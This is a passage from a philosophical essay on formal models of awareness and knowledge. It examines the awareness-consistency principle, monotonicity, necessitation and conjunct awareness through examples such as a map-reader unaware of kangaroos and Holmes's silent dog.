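In state 1, the map-reader can entertain S, ¬S, Ω and ∅, and we can suppose she believes S and Ω. She can entertain both, so the condition holds. The events that follow from her beliefs are S, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and Ω. Elliott calls these her implicit beliefs in the broad sense. Her implicit beliefs in the narrow sense are only S and Ω, the two she can entertain.

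Elliott thinks the narrow notion matters more for judging whether someone is rational. A person who fails to act on a consequence she could have worked out deserves at least a little criticism. But nobody is irrational for lacking a way to represent kangaroos, so it would be unfair to criticise the map-reader for not acting on {1, 2, 3}.

Narrow implicit belief looks much like explicit belief in Fagin and Halpern's sense, since both consist of whatever the agent's information entails and she is aware of. But Fagin and Halpern begin with the information and cut it down to get explicit belief, while Elliott begins with explicit beliefs and asks what they entail. That avoids the trouble with the exam. Student *b* does not explicitly believe the theorem about exterior angles, and without it her other beliefs do not entail that x is 30 degrees. (This assumes that the model contains states in which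 the theorem is false, as Kubono and Tojo's does.)

Elliott's order also allows for agents who reason badly. They can believe two events without believing their conjunction, or believe an event without believing its simplest consequences. But he requires them to believe Ω if they can entertain it. He also assumes symmetry, and that anyone who can entertain two events can entertain their conjunction.

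Holliday objects to models of unawareness that merely list, for each state, the events the agent is unaware of, because a list doesn't explain why she is unaware of them. Elliott's function A is open to this objection, although the closure conditions give it some structure. Lists are more useful for modeling belief, because if the agent may be irrational, there may be no simple rule that generates her beliefs.

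Holliday also shows when we can replace the axiom with a definition. Holliday uses separate operators for knowledge, belief and awareness, and assumes that knowledge implies belief and belief implies awareness, so the principle follows. Another axiom is that if an agent knows E, E entails F and she is aware of F, then she knows F. Holliday proves that any system satisfying these and a few other axioms has a model in which knowledge is information plus awareness. So for agents who reason perfectly about what they can conceive, it makes little difference whether we state the principle as an axiom or define knowledge so that it holds. Elliott's approach is more general because it also covers agents who reason badly.

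Another advantage of an axiom is that a theorist can remove it without rebuilding the rest of the model, as Elliott suggests for the attentional and deliberative senses of "aware".

### Partitional models

Fritz and Lederman give a model that does not guarantee the principle. It keeps the usual rule for knowledge, K(E) = L(E), and assigns to each state a partition of Ω into cells. The agent is aware of an event at a state if every cell of that state's partition lies wholly inside or wholly outside the event.

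In the models of attention, people attend to questions. A partition represents a question, with one cell for each complete answer. Someone who attends to a question also attends to all its partial answers, which are the unions of cells. Fritz and Lederman use the same models for conceivability. If the agent has the concepts of negation and conjunction, including conjunctions of infinitely many events, then the events she can conceive of are also the unions of cells in some partition.

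Their example has four states. These are unrelated to the map-reader's.

| State | States she considers possible | Cells of her partition | Does she know {2, 3}? | Is she aware of {2, 3}? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | no | no |
| 2 | 2 | {1}, {2}, {3, 4} | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 | {1}, {3}, {2, 4} | yes | no |
| 4 | 4 | {1}, {4}, {2, 3} | no | yes |

At state 2 her information is {2}, so she has ruled out every other state. She knows {2, 3}, because {2} is a subset of it. But she is not aware of {2, 3}, because it contains state 3 but not state 4, and the two belong to the same cell. She knows all eight events that contain state 2 but is aware of only four of them, {2}, {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and Ω, so the other four violate the principle. Across all states, K({2, 3}) = {2, 3} and A({2, 3}) = {4}, so she is aware of {2, 3} only at state 4, where it is false.

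The principle holds at state 1. She considers all four states possible there, so she knows only Ω, and she is aware of Ω because it never splits a cell. She is also aware of {1}, {2, 3, 4} and ∅, and unaware of the other twelve events.

The principle holds at state 1, but she does not know that it does, because she considers state 2 possible, and there she knows {2, 3} without being aware of it. A theorist who uses the model only to describe her at state 1 can still say that she obeys the principle, even though the model contains violations elsewhere. If knowledge is instead defined as information plus awareness, the principle holds in every state.

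We could easily add the principle to this example by saying that, at state 2, the agent explicitly knows only the four events she is aware of. Fritz and Lederman do something similar for belief when they apply their models to decision theory. They start with an agent's probabilities for all events and keep only those for the events she is attending to when she makes a choice. Her explicit beliefs are the events that she attends to and gives probability one.

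Separating the two kinds of belief helps describe attention. An agent's explicit beliefs can change as her attention moves from one question to another, even though her underlying probabilities stay the same and she learns and forgets nothing. Fritz and Lederman suggest that this could represent failures of recall and framing effects, in which people choose differently depending on how their options are described.

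Other logicians have studied a kind of knowledge that does not require awareness. *Implicit, explicit and speculative knowledge* (2018) introduces "speculative knowledge" to allow reasoning about unawareness. In an example from the University of Liverpool's *Department Seminar Series*, someone who is unaware of *p* still speculatively knows "*p* or not *p*". The awareness-consistency principle, restated for sentences, is therefore false of speculative knowledge.

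### What a definition leaves open

If we define knowledge as information plus awareness, no example can refute the principle. On that definition, people who are not thinking about the stars know only implicitly that there are more than four, whereas in a partitional model they know it without being aware of it. People have the same information and attend to the same things under both descriptions, which differ only in which state counts as knowledge.

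The principle is more than an empty convention, because "explicit knowledge" and "awareness" name things we already want to describe. Explicit knowledge is supposed to be available to the person who has it, so the geometry exam counts against Fagin and Halpern's definition, under which student *b* explicitly knows an answer she cannot give. Awareness is supposed to mean having something in mind or being able to conceive of it, so the overconfident investor counts against Modica and Rustichini's definition. Both definitions make the principle true, so its truth under a definition is no evidence that the definition is good.

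The principle also rules out very little until we have an independent way to decide which events the agent is aware of. If A(E) = Ω for every event E, the principle is true no matter what she knows. In the map-reader's case, Fagin and Halpern's approach satisfies the principle because it implies that she doesn't know S ∪ C. Modica and Rustichini's definition, combined with the usual rule for knowledge, satisfies it by making her aware of both S ∪ C and kangaroos. The principle doesn't favor either result, but the first is preferable because she has no concept of a kangaroo.

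The substantive question for the conceptual version of the principle is therefore still what a person must be able to represent in order to know an event. If Elliott is right that she must be able to distinguish the event holding from it not holding, the map-reader does not know S ∪ C, even though she knows S and S ∪ C follows from it.

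## Why knowing every consequence conflicts with the principle

The usual rule for knowledge is monotone, so the map-reader knows everything that follows from anything she knows. Adding the awareness-consistency principle turns this into a claim about awareness:

1. **Monotonicity.** If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F).
2. **Awareness-consistency.** K(F) ⊆ A(F).
3. **Conclusion.** If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ A(F).

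In words, if someone knows an event, they are aware of every event it entails. The proof only chains two inclusions, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

An example of Holliday's shows why the conclusion is hard to accept. It concerns two players, Ann and Bob, whom we can imagine as drivers approaching the same crossing. They play a *Nash equilibrium* if neither could do better by changing only their own plan, for instance if Ann always goes and Bob always stops. They play a *correlated equilibrium* if each follows a signal, such as a traffic light, and neither could do better by ignoring it while the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. (Ann always going and Bob always stopping is what a light would produce if it were stuck on green for her and red for him.)

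Suppose an economist knows that Ann and Bob will play a Nash equilibrium but has no concept of a correlated equilibrium. Game theorists in the 1960s were in this position, since Robert Aumann introduced the concept only in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so by monotonicity she knows that Ann and Bob will play a correlated equilibrium. By the principle, she is then aware of that event, which contradicts the assumption that she lacks the concept.

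Holliday uses the example only to argue that someone can be aware of an event without being aware of what it entails. The argument above derives its conclusion from the monotonicity of knowledge and doesn't assume that being aware of an event means being aware of what it entails.

Modica and Rustichini describe a more drastic version of the conflict for sentences. If a subject knows *p*, then by monotonicity she knows "*p* or *q*" for any *q*. They think it reasonable that whoever knows "*p* or *q*" is aware of *q*. So knowing any one thing makes her aware of every *q*. The conflict is more limited for events, because the event S ∪ C is just the set {1, 2, 3}, and C is not a separate component of it in the way that a clause about kangaroos is a component of the sentence.

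### Counting the events

We can calculate the damage in the four-state model. The map-reader's information in state 1 is {1, 2}.

- By monotonicity, she knows every event that contains both of these states: {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and Ω.
- By the principle, she is aware of these four events.
- By symmetry, she is also aware of their complements: {3, 4}, {4}, {3} and ∅.

She must therefore be aware of at least eight of the sixteen events, namely those that contain both states 1 and 2 or neither. The premises allow her to be unaware of the other eight, including C, the event that there are kangaroos at Cape York.

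But she must be aware of {3}, the event that Sydney is inland and there are kangaroos at Cape York, and of {4}, the event that Sydney is inland and there are none. So she must be able to distinguish kangaroos being there from their not being there supposing that Sydney is inland, which she knows is false, even though she may be unable to do so supposing that it is on the coast. It is hard to see what concept could draw the distinction only in the first case. In the partitional models of Fritz and Lederman, states 3 and 4 would each need a cell of their own, while states 1 and 2 could share one.

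The numbers depend on how much her information rules out.

| Her information | Events she knows | Events she must be aware of |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 4 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 8 |
| {1} | 8 | 16 |

In general, if there are *n* states and she considers *m* of them possible, she knows 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ events and must be aware of twice as many. Each further state she rules out doubles both numbers. Symmetry makes the problem worse but does not cause it, because without symmetry she would still have to be aware of the 2ⁿ⁻ᵐ events she knows.

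In the last row, she has ruled out every state but the actual one and is aware of everything. The more she knows, the more she must be aware of, and she must be able to distinguish possibilities she has already ruled out. This seems backwards, since learning that Sydney is on the coast does not teach someone what a kangaroo is.

William III's case is just as odd, because he would need the concept of a nuclear war to be certain of peace but not to be unsure whether there will be a war. If he knows that there will be peace, he considers only one of the three states possible, so he must be aware of all eight events in his model, including nuclear war. If he has no idea whether there will be a war, he considers all three states possible and only has to be aware of Ω and ∅.

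The argument does not rule out unawareness, because an agent can satisfy both monotonicity and the principle and still be unaware of many events, provided she knows very little. In Fritz and Lederman's four-state example, both hold at state 1, where the agent knows only Ω and is unaware of twelve events.

### Restricting monotonicity

The standard repair is to require an agent to know a consequence only if she is aware of it:

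If E ⊆ F, then K(E) ∩ A(F) ⊆ K(F).

Holliday calls this *awareness-restricted monotonicity*. It blocks the argument because we can no longer infer that she knows F, and is therefore aware of it, without first assuming that she is aware of it. Combining the restricted condition with the principle gives, whenever E ⊆ F,

K(E) ∩ K(F) = K(E) ∩ A(F).

So someone who knows E also knows F exactly when she is aware of F.

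Suppose again that the map-reader's information is {1, 2} and that she is aware only of S, ¬S, Ω and ∅. If she knows S, she must also know Ω, because S entails it and she is aware of it. S also entails {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, but she is aware of neither, so she doesn't have to know them, and by the principle she doesn't. She therefore knows two events, S and Ω, instead of four, and she doesn't have to be aware of any events beyond the original four.

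If she learns what a kangaroo is, she becomes aware of all sixteen events, so she also knows {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}. The economist likewise needs only an explanation of correlated equilibrium, not more evidence about Ann and Bob.

Modica and Rustichini's repair limits automatic inferences to those between sentences that contain the same atomic sentences. They point out that someone who is aware of less need not reason less well, and they give their subject full deductive power within what she is aware of.

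Their rule does let her get from *p* to "*p* or *q*" if she is aware of *q*. On their definition, being aware of *q* means that she either knows *q* or knows that she does not know it. In both cases she knows "*q* or not *q*", a tautology whose only atomic sentence is *q*. She can combine this with *p* to get "*p* and (*q* or not *q*)", which implies "*p* or *q*" and contains the same atomic sentences. So she knows "*p* or *q*", as awareness-restricted monotonicity would require.

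### Broad and narrow informational content

Elliott distinguishes the *broad* informational content of someone's beliefs, which is everything they entail, from the *narrow* content, which is the part of it that she can entertain. This distinction gives a reason to restrict monotonicity that is independent of the wish to save the principle.

Suppose Iggy and Jiggy both have mental maps with Sydney on the coast, but only Jiggy's map has a symbol for kangaroos in its key. Both maps entail that Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York, so this disjunction belongs to the broad content of both. But only Jiggy can imagine the ways it might be true and use it in reasoning.

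Elliott allows Iggy to be as good at logic as we like, with unlimited working memory and time. Even so, Iggy can never get the missing distinction by reasoning with the ones he already has. Hoek's character Joe, by contrast, could work out how many eggs he has by thinking for a moment.

This explains why the restriction should depend on awareness and not on how hard a consequence is to work out. If knowledge is supposed to be available for reasoning and decisions, Iggy's information about kangaroos doesn't qualify. But awareness-restricted monotonicity is an idealisation, because it requires people to know every consequence they can entertain, however long it would take to derive. Elliott imposes the corresponding condition on belief only when he wants to model rational agents. If these agents also believe the conjunction of everything they believe, they have drawn every conclusion their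 concepts allow.

A theorist who wants unrestricted monotonicity can keep it for implicit knowledge, as Belardinelli and Schipper's models do. But some of this knowledge is strange, because an agent who is unaware of an event implicitly knows that she is unaware of it, although she can never know this explicitly. We therefore can't describe implicit knowledge simply as what she would know if she had the missing concepts, because if she had them, she would no longer be unaware of the event.

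### Unawareness of theorems

So far, becoming aware of an event has given an agent knowledge of that same event. In *Unawareness of Theorems*, the economist Spyros Galanis studies how becoming aware of one thing can give an agent knowledge of something else that she was already aware of.

His example is a version of the barking dog story. Watson is aware of the question whether there was an intruder, but the question whether the dog barked has never crossed his mind. Holmes is aware of both questions. There are three possible states:

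- In *a*, there was an intruder and the dog barked.
- In *b*, there was no intruder and the dog barked.
- In *c*, there was no intruder and the dog did not bark.

The theorem that no barking implies no intruder rules out the fourth combination, an intruder and a silent dog. So in state *c* Holmes knows that there was no intruder, but Watson does not.

If Holmes mentions the dog, Watson can realize that it was silent. The silence entails that there was no intruder, and Watson is already aware of that possibility, so by awareness-restricted monotonicity he now knows that there was no intruder.

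In this example, whether Watson knows that there was no intruder depends on where the restricted inference starts. If he knows everything that he is aware of and that his available information entails, he knows this even before Holmes mentions the dog. Suppose the inference starts instead from what he *knows*. By the awareness-consistency principle, he does not know that the dog was silent, because he is unaware of it. He then has nothing from which to infer that there was no intruder, so the principle explains why he does not know this even though he is aware of it.

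Kubono and Tojo make the same distinction in their logic of the geometry exam. A student explicitly knows every consequence of her explicit knowledge that she is aware of, but she can be aware of a consequence of her implicit knowledge without knowing it explicitly.

Galanis's model has a separate state space for each vocabulary and a separate knowledge operator for each state space. His formal result, *Awareness Leads to Knowledge*, is that a description of someone's knowledge in a richer vocabulary includes all the knowledge that a description in a poorer one includes, and may include more. Galanis calls this a comparative statics property, meaning that it compares descriptions and, despite the result's name, does not predict what an agent would learn if her awareness grew.

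In the example, the result applies to Watson's view of Holmes. Watson's own state space contains only "intruder" and "no intruder". States *b* and *c* both correspond to "no intruder", but Holmes knows there was no intruder only in *c*. An earlier model by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper requires Holmes's information in Watson's simplified state to match the simplified version of his information in both *b* and *c*. That is impossible, because his information leaves an intruder possible in *b* but not in *c*. Galanis drops this requirement. Watson can then conclude that Holmes does not know whether there was an intruder, which is reasonable given what Watson is aware of, but wrong.

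Mistakes like this can affect trade. In the standard model, two people who start with the same probabilities cannot agree to disagree: if it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to an event, those probabilities must be equal. Galanis shows that this still holds for probabilities expressed in the shared vocabulary. But a trader who uses a theorem that the other is unaware of may actually have a different probability, so the two can agree to disagree and trade.

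### What the restriction gives up

Fritz and Lederman state monotonicity as the condition that whoever knows a conjunction knows each conjunct. This is equivalent to the usual version, because E = E ∩ F whenever E entails F. If monotonicity is restricted, someone can therefore know a conjunction without knowing its conjuncts. For example, the map-reader knows S, which is the intersection of S ∪ C and S ∪ ¬C, but knows neither of those two events.

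The map-reader thinks of S only as the event that Sydney is on the coast. Her knowing S without knowing both conjuncts sounds absurd if we imagine her thinking, "Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos at Cape York, and Sydney is on the coast or there are none." But anyone who can think that is aware of both conjuncts, and the restricted condition then requires her to know both. Modica and Rustichini can keep the unrestricted rule for conjunctions because they work with sentences and assume that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of each conjunct.

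The restriction does not exclude any knowledge that people gain by deduction. To deduce F from E, a person has to entertain F, so she is already aware of it in the conceptual sense. Unrestricted monotonicity adds only knowledge of consequences that she could not deduce with the concepts she has.

A more practical loss is that the possibility correspondence no longer determines what an agent knows. In a standard model with the usual rule, a theorist can work out everything the agent knows at ω from P(ω). With the restriction, the theorist must also specify what the agent is aware of. Inferring an agent's information from her knowledge also becomes harder. Suppose the map-reader is aware only of S, ¬S, Ω and ∅, and knows whichever of them her information entails. She then knows exactly S and Ω whether her information is {1, 2} or {1}.

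Fritz and Lederman avoid these problems by keeping monotonicity and giving up the principle. This is reasonable if "aware" means attending to an event, but if it means having the concepts needed to think about it, the economist would know that Ann and Bob will play a correlated equilibrium without being able to think so or use the fact in any inference. Restricting monotonicity seems the smaller loss, although necessitation would still imply that she knows Ω, whatever else she knows.

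## The argument from knowing a tautology to being aware of everything

Restricting monotonicity leaves necessitation in place, so the map-reader still knows the trivial event Ω. A second argument starts from this knowledge and concludes that she is aware of every event. Let F be any event, for instance that there are kangaroos at Cape York.

1. She knows Ω. (Necessitation)
2. So she is aware of Ω. (The awareness-consistency principle)
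3. So she is aware of ∅, the negation of Ω. (Symmetry)
4. ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F. (Identity of logically equivalent events)
5. So she is aware of ∅ ∩ F, and therefore of F. (Conjunct awareness)

*Conjunct awareness* is the condition that anyone aware of a conjunction is also aware of each conjunct, or A(E ∩ F) ⊆ A(E) ∩ A(F). It seems harmless, since someone who can think that Sydney is on the coast and there are kangaroos at Cape York can surely think that there are kangaroos at Cape York.

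The fourth premise is easy to miss because in a standard model it is just a fact about sets. The sentence "Sydney is on the coast and Sydney is not on the coast" is true in no state, so it expresses ∅. Adding "and there are kangaroos at Cape York" gives a longer sentence that is also true in no state, so it expresses ∅ too. If the map-reader is aware of what the shorter sentence expresses, she is therefore aware of what the longer one expresses. By conjunct awareness, she is then aware of the event that there are kangaroos at Cape York.

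This argument implies that she is aware of all sixteen events whatever her information, whereas the argument from monotonicity implied that she is aware of more events the more she knows. Awareness-restricted monotonicity does not block this argument, because no step involves inferring one piece of knowledge from another.

### The same conclusion without knowledge

Only the first two steps mention knowledge, and Fritz and Lederman show that the argument does not need them. By their Theorem 3, if symmetry and conjunct awareness hold at a state in any standard state-space model, an agent who is aware of at least one event at that state is aware of every event there. To prove this, suppose she is aware of E.

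- E is the same event as E ∩ Ω, so by conjunct awareness she is aware of Ω.
- By symmetry, she is aware of ∅.
- ∅ is the same event as ∅ ∩ F, so by conjunct awareness she is aware of F.

The absurd conclusion therefore does not depend on the awareness-consistency principle. Without the principle, only an agent who is aware of nothing would escape the conclusion, and Elliott doubts that something aware of nothing is an agent at all. Fritz and Lederman reject the principle for attention, but that alone would not keep Inspector Gregory from attending to everything as soon as he attended to the dog.

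The theorem allows an agent to be aware of everything or of nothing, and the principle rules out "nothing" for any agent who knows something. Necessitation ensures that every agent knows something, but the map-reader's knowledge that Sydney is on the coast would also be enough.

Conjunct awareness is also stronger than it sounds. Holliday points out that it requires anyone who is aware of an event to be aware of everything that event entails, because E = E ∩ F whenever E entails F. The economist with no concept of a correlated equilibrium is a counterexample to this requirement.

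A theorist who shares the doubts of Dekel and colleagues about symmetry might give up symmetry instead, and the theorem fails without it. An agent aware of Ω alone satisfies conjunct awareness, because Ω is not the intersection of any two smaller events. But giving up symmetry does little for the map-reader, who can think that Sydney is on the coast and can also think that it is inland. She is aware of S and of ¬S whether or not symmetry holds in general. If she can combine the two, she is aware of S ∩ ¬S, which is ∅, and so of everything. (Elliott's version of the argument also reaches ∅ by conjoining an event with its negation.) Even if she can't combine them, conjunct awareness makes her aware of seven events, four of which are about kangaroos, including S ∪ C, the event that caused the original problem.

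### Why one state is enough

Theorem 3 requires its two axioms to hold only at the state its conclusion is about. This matters because a model usually contains states the theorist doesn't want to describe. Fritz and Lederman imagine an agent who knows that someone will flip a coin but will not learn how it lands. A theorist who wants to predict only what the agent does if it lands heads must still include a state in which it lands tails, because the agent is ignorant of the outcome in that she hasn't ruled that state out. Fritz and Lederman call the heads state "real" because it represents a situation the theorist wants to describe, while the tails state is in the model only to specify what the agent knows.

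An argument that an axiom is true of agents supports imposing it at the real states but not, by itself, at the others. So someone who accepts the argument can still avoid the conclusion of a result that requires its axioms at every state, by denying that they all hold at the other states.

The 1998 theorem of Dekel and colleagues leaves this way out open, because it assumes that K(U(E)), the event that an agent knows she is unaware of E, equals ∅. An event is empty only if it fails at every state. If the axiom holds at just one state, it follows only that this state is outside K(U(E)), which may still contain other states.

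The proof of Theorem 3, by contrast, uses only the events E, F, Ω and ∅. It does not depend on what the agent knows or is aware of at other states, so adding odd states to the model cannot block it. Fritz and Lederman's four-state example satisfies the 1998 axioms at state 1, although the agent is unaware of many events there. The example is consistent with Theorem 3 only because conjunct awareness fails at state 1 itself, where the agent is aware of ∅ but not of {2, 3}.

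### Denying that the agent knows Ω

On Holliday's view, being aware of an event requires only being aware of *some* sentence that one understands and that expresses the event. "It is raining or it is not raining" expresses Ω, so the map-reader can be aware of Ω and know it without understanding any sentence about kangaroos. Necessitation therefore need not be the argument's weak point, even if it seems generous to credit the map-reader with knowing that there are kangaroos at Cape York or there are not.

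Denying necessitation also achieves little as long as knowledge is monotone. *Knowing that you do not know everything*, by the economist Alex Rathke, does without necessitation but keeps factivity and monotonicity, which together imply

K(E) ⊆ E ∩ K(Ω).

An agent who knows at least one event therefore knows Ω, because every event entails it. An agent who does not know Ω knows nothing, and cannot know that it knows nothing, since that would be knowing something.

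Rathke suggests that K(Ω) could serve as an awareness operator. But K(Ω) is a single set of states, and each state either belongs to it or does not, so it cannot represent the map-reader, who is aware of one event and unaware of another at the same state.

Two earlier proposals by Rathke also keep a single state space and revise the rule for knowledge. Both are replies to the 1998 theorem, which uses necessitation too, but they might also stop the present argument.

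**The 2023 proposal.** Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, counts an agent as unaware of E if she does not know E, does not know that she does not know it, and so on at every level. The revised knowledge operator removes the states of unawareness from the states of knowledge:

K′(E) = K(E) \ U(E).

This changes nothing for events other than Ω, because no agent knows an event while being unaware of it in this sense. But Rathke takes U(Ω) to contain every state at which the agent is unaware of some event, so the agent knows Ω only at states where she is aware of every event.

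Rathke gets this result from a theorem that any unawareness violates necessitation. The iterated definition alone does not give it, because by the usual rule everyone knows Ω, so U(Ω) would be empty and necessitation would still hold. The proof of the theorem begins from the fact that negative introspection implies necessitation. Nobody knows ∅, so the event of not knowing ∅ is Ω, and by negative introspection everyone knows Ω. Since unawareness violates negative introspection, Rathke concludes that it also violates necessitation.

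That does not follow, because negative introspection can fail for one event and hold for ∅. This happens in one of Rathke's own examples, which has three states, with P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c the agent is unaware of {a}, in the iterated sense, and negative introspection fails for {a}. Yet by the usual rule she knows Ω in every state. So unawareness does not imply that necessitation fails, and the proposal only stipulates that it does.

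Suppose we accept the stipulation and add a fourth state, d, with P(d) = {d}, leaving the other three possibility sets unchanged. At c the agent has now ruled out d, so she knows {a, b, c}. She is still unaware of {a}, so by the revised rule she does not know Ω, even though {a, b, c} entails it. Monotonicity therefore fails, so the first step of the tautology argument fails too.

But she knows {a, b, c}, so she is aware of it, and the argument of Theorem 3 can start from that event. The proposal avoids the theorem's conclusion by making her unaware of Ω, which violates conjunct awareness because {a, b, c} is the same event as {a, b, c} ∩ Ω. This violation, rather than the loss of necessitation, allows her to remain unaware of {a}. The same violation occurs wherever an agent is aware of some events and not others, because the proposal makes anyone who is unaware of any event unaware of Ω.

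**The 2024 proposal.** Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, allows P(ω) to be empty. The idea is that an agent who cannot conceive of a state cannot associate any set of states with it. Under the usual rule this would have a bizarre effect, because the empty set is a subset of every event, and she would know everything there. The revised rule therefore requires P(ω) to be non-empty:

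K′(E) = {ω ∈ Ω : ∅ ≠ P(ω) ⊆ E}.

At any state ω where P(ω) is empty, the agent knows no event, not even Ω, and is unaware of every event. Rathke's example has four states, with P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = ∅ and P(d) = {a, b, c, d}.

At c, the tautology argument stops at its first step, but the agent there is aware of nothing, which is the case Theorem 3 already permits. State d is more interesting because the agent knows Ω there, and the definitions still allow her to be unaware of {a}. All the premises about knowledge hold at d, and she is aware of both Ω and ∅. The argument fails only because conjunct awareness fails again, since she is aware of ∅ = ∅ ∩ {a} but not of {a}.

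The map-reader's position resembles neither state. Rathke interprets the unawareness at c as the kind that survives introspection, and the unawareness at d as a kind that the agent might resolve by introspection. Introspection cannot teach the map-reader what a kangaroo is, so her unawareness ought to be like that at c. But then she would not know that Sydney is on the coast.

The motivation for the empty set is also doubtful. The map-reader can't single out state 1 in thought, but when state 1 obtains, her map still lets her rule out states 3 and 4. So what she considers possible in state 1 does not depend on whether she can single it out.

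**Elliott's weaker axiom.** Elliott replaces necessitation with the condition that whoever is aware of Ω believes it. For knowledge, the corresponding condition is

A(Ω) ⊆ K(Ω).

An agent who is aware of nothing satisfies this without knowing Ω. For everyone else it makes no difference. An agent who is aware of some event E is also aware, by Elliott's conditions on awareness, of E ∩ ¬E, which is ∅, and so of Ω. Then, by the axiom, she believes Ω.

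Elliott adopts the axiom mainly for simplicity and shows how to do without it, although he finds it hard to imagine an agent who does not accept the simplest tautologies. The axiom is weaker than necessitation, but it cannot stop the argument. Elliott instead blocks the argument by rejecting conjunct awareness.

### Conjunct awareness or the identity of events

Rejecting conjunct awareness is enough by itself to block the argument, as the map-reader's model shows. If she knows an event exactly when her information implies it and she is aware of it, then necessitation, the awareness-consistency principle and symmetry all hold, and logically equivalent sentences express the same event. But conjunct awareness fails, because she is aware of ∅, which equals ∅ ∩ C, and is not aware of C.

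Elliott, Holliday, and Fritz and Lederman all respond this way, arguing that a set of states has no conjuncts for an agent to be aware of. Their opponents think that anyone who grasps a conjunction must grasp its parts, and they reject step 4 instead. In the model of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, as *Awareness Logic* (2020) presents it, an event is a set of states together with a state space rich enough to express it. Conjoining two events can require a richer space than either event needs alone. So adding "and there are kangaroos at Cape York" to a contradiction about Sydney produces a different event, even though neither event can ever hold. The map-reader is aware only of the contradiction about Sydney.

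## First defence: events are sets of possibilities and have no parts

Anyone who rejects conjunct awareness should explain why it seems so obvious. Elliott, Holliday, and Fritz and Lederman give much the same explanation, which is that the principle is plausible for sentences, and we apply it to events without noticing that events don't have parts as sentences do.

"The dog barked or it did not bark" contains the shorter sentence "the dog barked", and nobody can understand the whole without understanding that part. But in a standard model, the whole sentence expresses the event Ω. "It is raining or it is not raining" expresses the same event, so Ω is no more about dogs than about rain. The event that the dog barked is a subset of Ω, but so is every other event. A subset of an event is a more specific way for it to hold, and people can usually think of an event without being able to think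 of every way it could hold. Someone can think that there is a bird in the garden without having a concept of each species.

Numbers are similar. Five is the square root of 25, but a child can count five apples without having heard of square roots. The phrase "the square root of 25" has a part that refers to 25, but the number five has no such part.

Holliday calls the usual argument for conjunct awareness, that anyone aware of a conjunction must be aware of each conjunct, "spurious" for this reason. The argument is tacitly about sentences. An event that is the intersection of two events may also be the union of two others, so it is not a conjunction in itself. For example, the map-reader's event S, that Sydney is on the coast, is {1, 2}, which is both the intersection of {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4} and the union of {1} and {2}. If she had to be aware of the two larger events because S is their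 intersection, it is hard to see why she would not also have to be aware of the two smaller ones because S is their union.

Even for sentences, the principle may have exceptions. Fritz and Lederman mention one that Fagin and Halpern noticed. A person might be able to process a very long sentence by recognising that it has the form "*p* and not *p*", without being able to process the complicated sentence in the place of *p*.

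### Holmes's pipe, sheep and black holes

Fritz and Lederman argue against conjunct awareness with two cases, one about attention and one about concepts. In the first, Inspector Gregory has talked to Holmes and is now alone, attending to the event that the dog barked in the night. He is not attending to whether Holmes is smoking a pipe at that moment. It seems natural to say that he is also not attending to the conditional event that the dog barked if Holmes is smoking.

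In elementary logic, that conditional is false only if Holmes is smoking and the dog did not bark. It therefore holds in every state where the dog barked, so the event that the dog barked is the intersection of itself and the conditional event. By conjunct awareness, Gregory would be attending to the conditional after all.

In the other case, someone has the concept of a sheep but not of a black hole. She can entertain the event that there is a sheep and there is no sheep. This event is ∅, which is also the event that there is a black hole and there is no black hole. By conjunct awareness, she could therefore entertain the event that there is a black hole.

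Both cases assume that logically equivalent sentences express the same event. A critic can agree that Gregory is not attending to the conditional but hold that adding it to "the dog barked" changes which event the sentence expresses. So the cases show that conjunct awareness conflicts with coarse-grained events, but not which of them to give up. The pipe case is more useful because it involves no tautologies or contradictions. Someone who wants finer distinctions only within Ω and ∅, so that a contradiction about sheep differs from one about black holes, would still have to explain Gregory's case.

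### From sentences to events

Holliday connects the two kinds of awareness with a *bridge principle*: an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of some sentence she understands that expresses the event. The map-reader can therefore be aware of Ω without understanding any sentence about kangaroos.

The bridge principle also explains what is right about conjunct awareness. Suppose someone is aware of and understands the sentence "Sydney is on the coast and there are kangaroos at Cape York". She is then aware of both clauses and understands them, so by the bridge principle she is aware of the events they express. The tautology argument, however, requires her to be aware of the parts of *every* sentence that expresses an event she is aware of, including sentences she could not understand.

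A model that contains only events cannot represent which sentence a person uses to think of one. An agent in the four-state model can therefore be aware of {1}, the event that Sydney is on the coast and there are kangaroos at Cape York, without being aware of either conjunct. This would be bizarre if the agent thought of {1} in those words. It would be less so if the agent used other words, but it is hard to say what those could be when the model has only two questions.

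Holliday notes that the bridge principle suggests a test for awareness of events, if we already have a test for awareness of sentences. We list the sentences that express the event and check whether the agent is aware of each one. If she is aware of the event, we eventually reach a sentence she is aware of. If she is unaware of it and the list is infinite, the search never ends, so the test cannot establish that she is unaware.

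To derive the awareness-consistency principle from the bridge principle, we need a matching premise about knowledge:

1. Whoever knows an event knows some sentence to be true that she understands and that expresses the event.
2. Whoever understands a sentence and knows it to be true is aware of that sentence.
3. Whoever is aware of a sentence that she understands is aware of the event it expresses. (One half of the bridge principle)
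4. So whoever knows an event is aware of it.

If being aware of a sentence means having the concepts to entertain what it expresses, the second premise is trivially true, because understanding the sentence already requires those concepts. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first premise, which is plausible for most of what adults know. Even someone who recognises a smell she cannot name can say "there's that smell again".

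A dog can know that its bowl is empty without understanding any sentence that expresses this, so it is not plausible that knowing an event requires understanding such a sentence. The bridge principle has a similar problem, because it implies that the dog is aware of nothing. One could say that the dog has sentences in its head, but as Elliott argues, it is doubtful that even every human belief has its own mental sentence.

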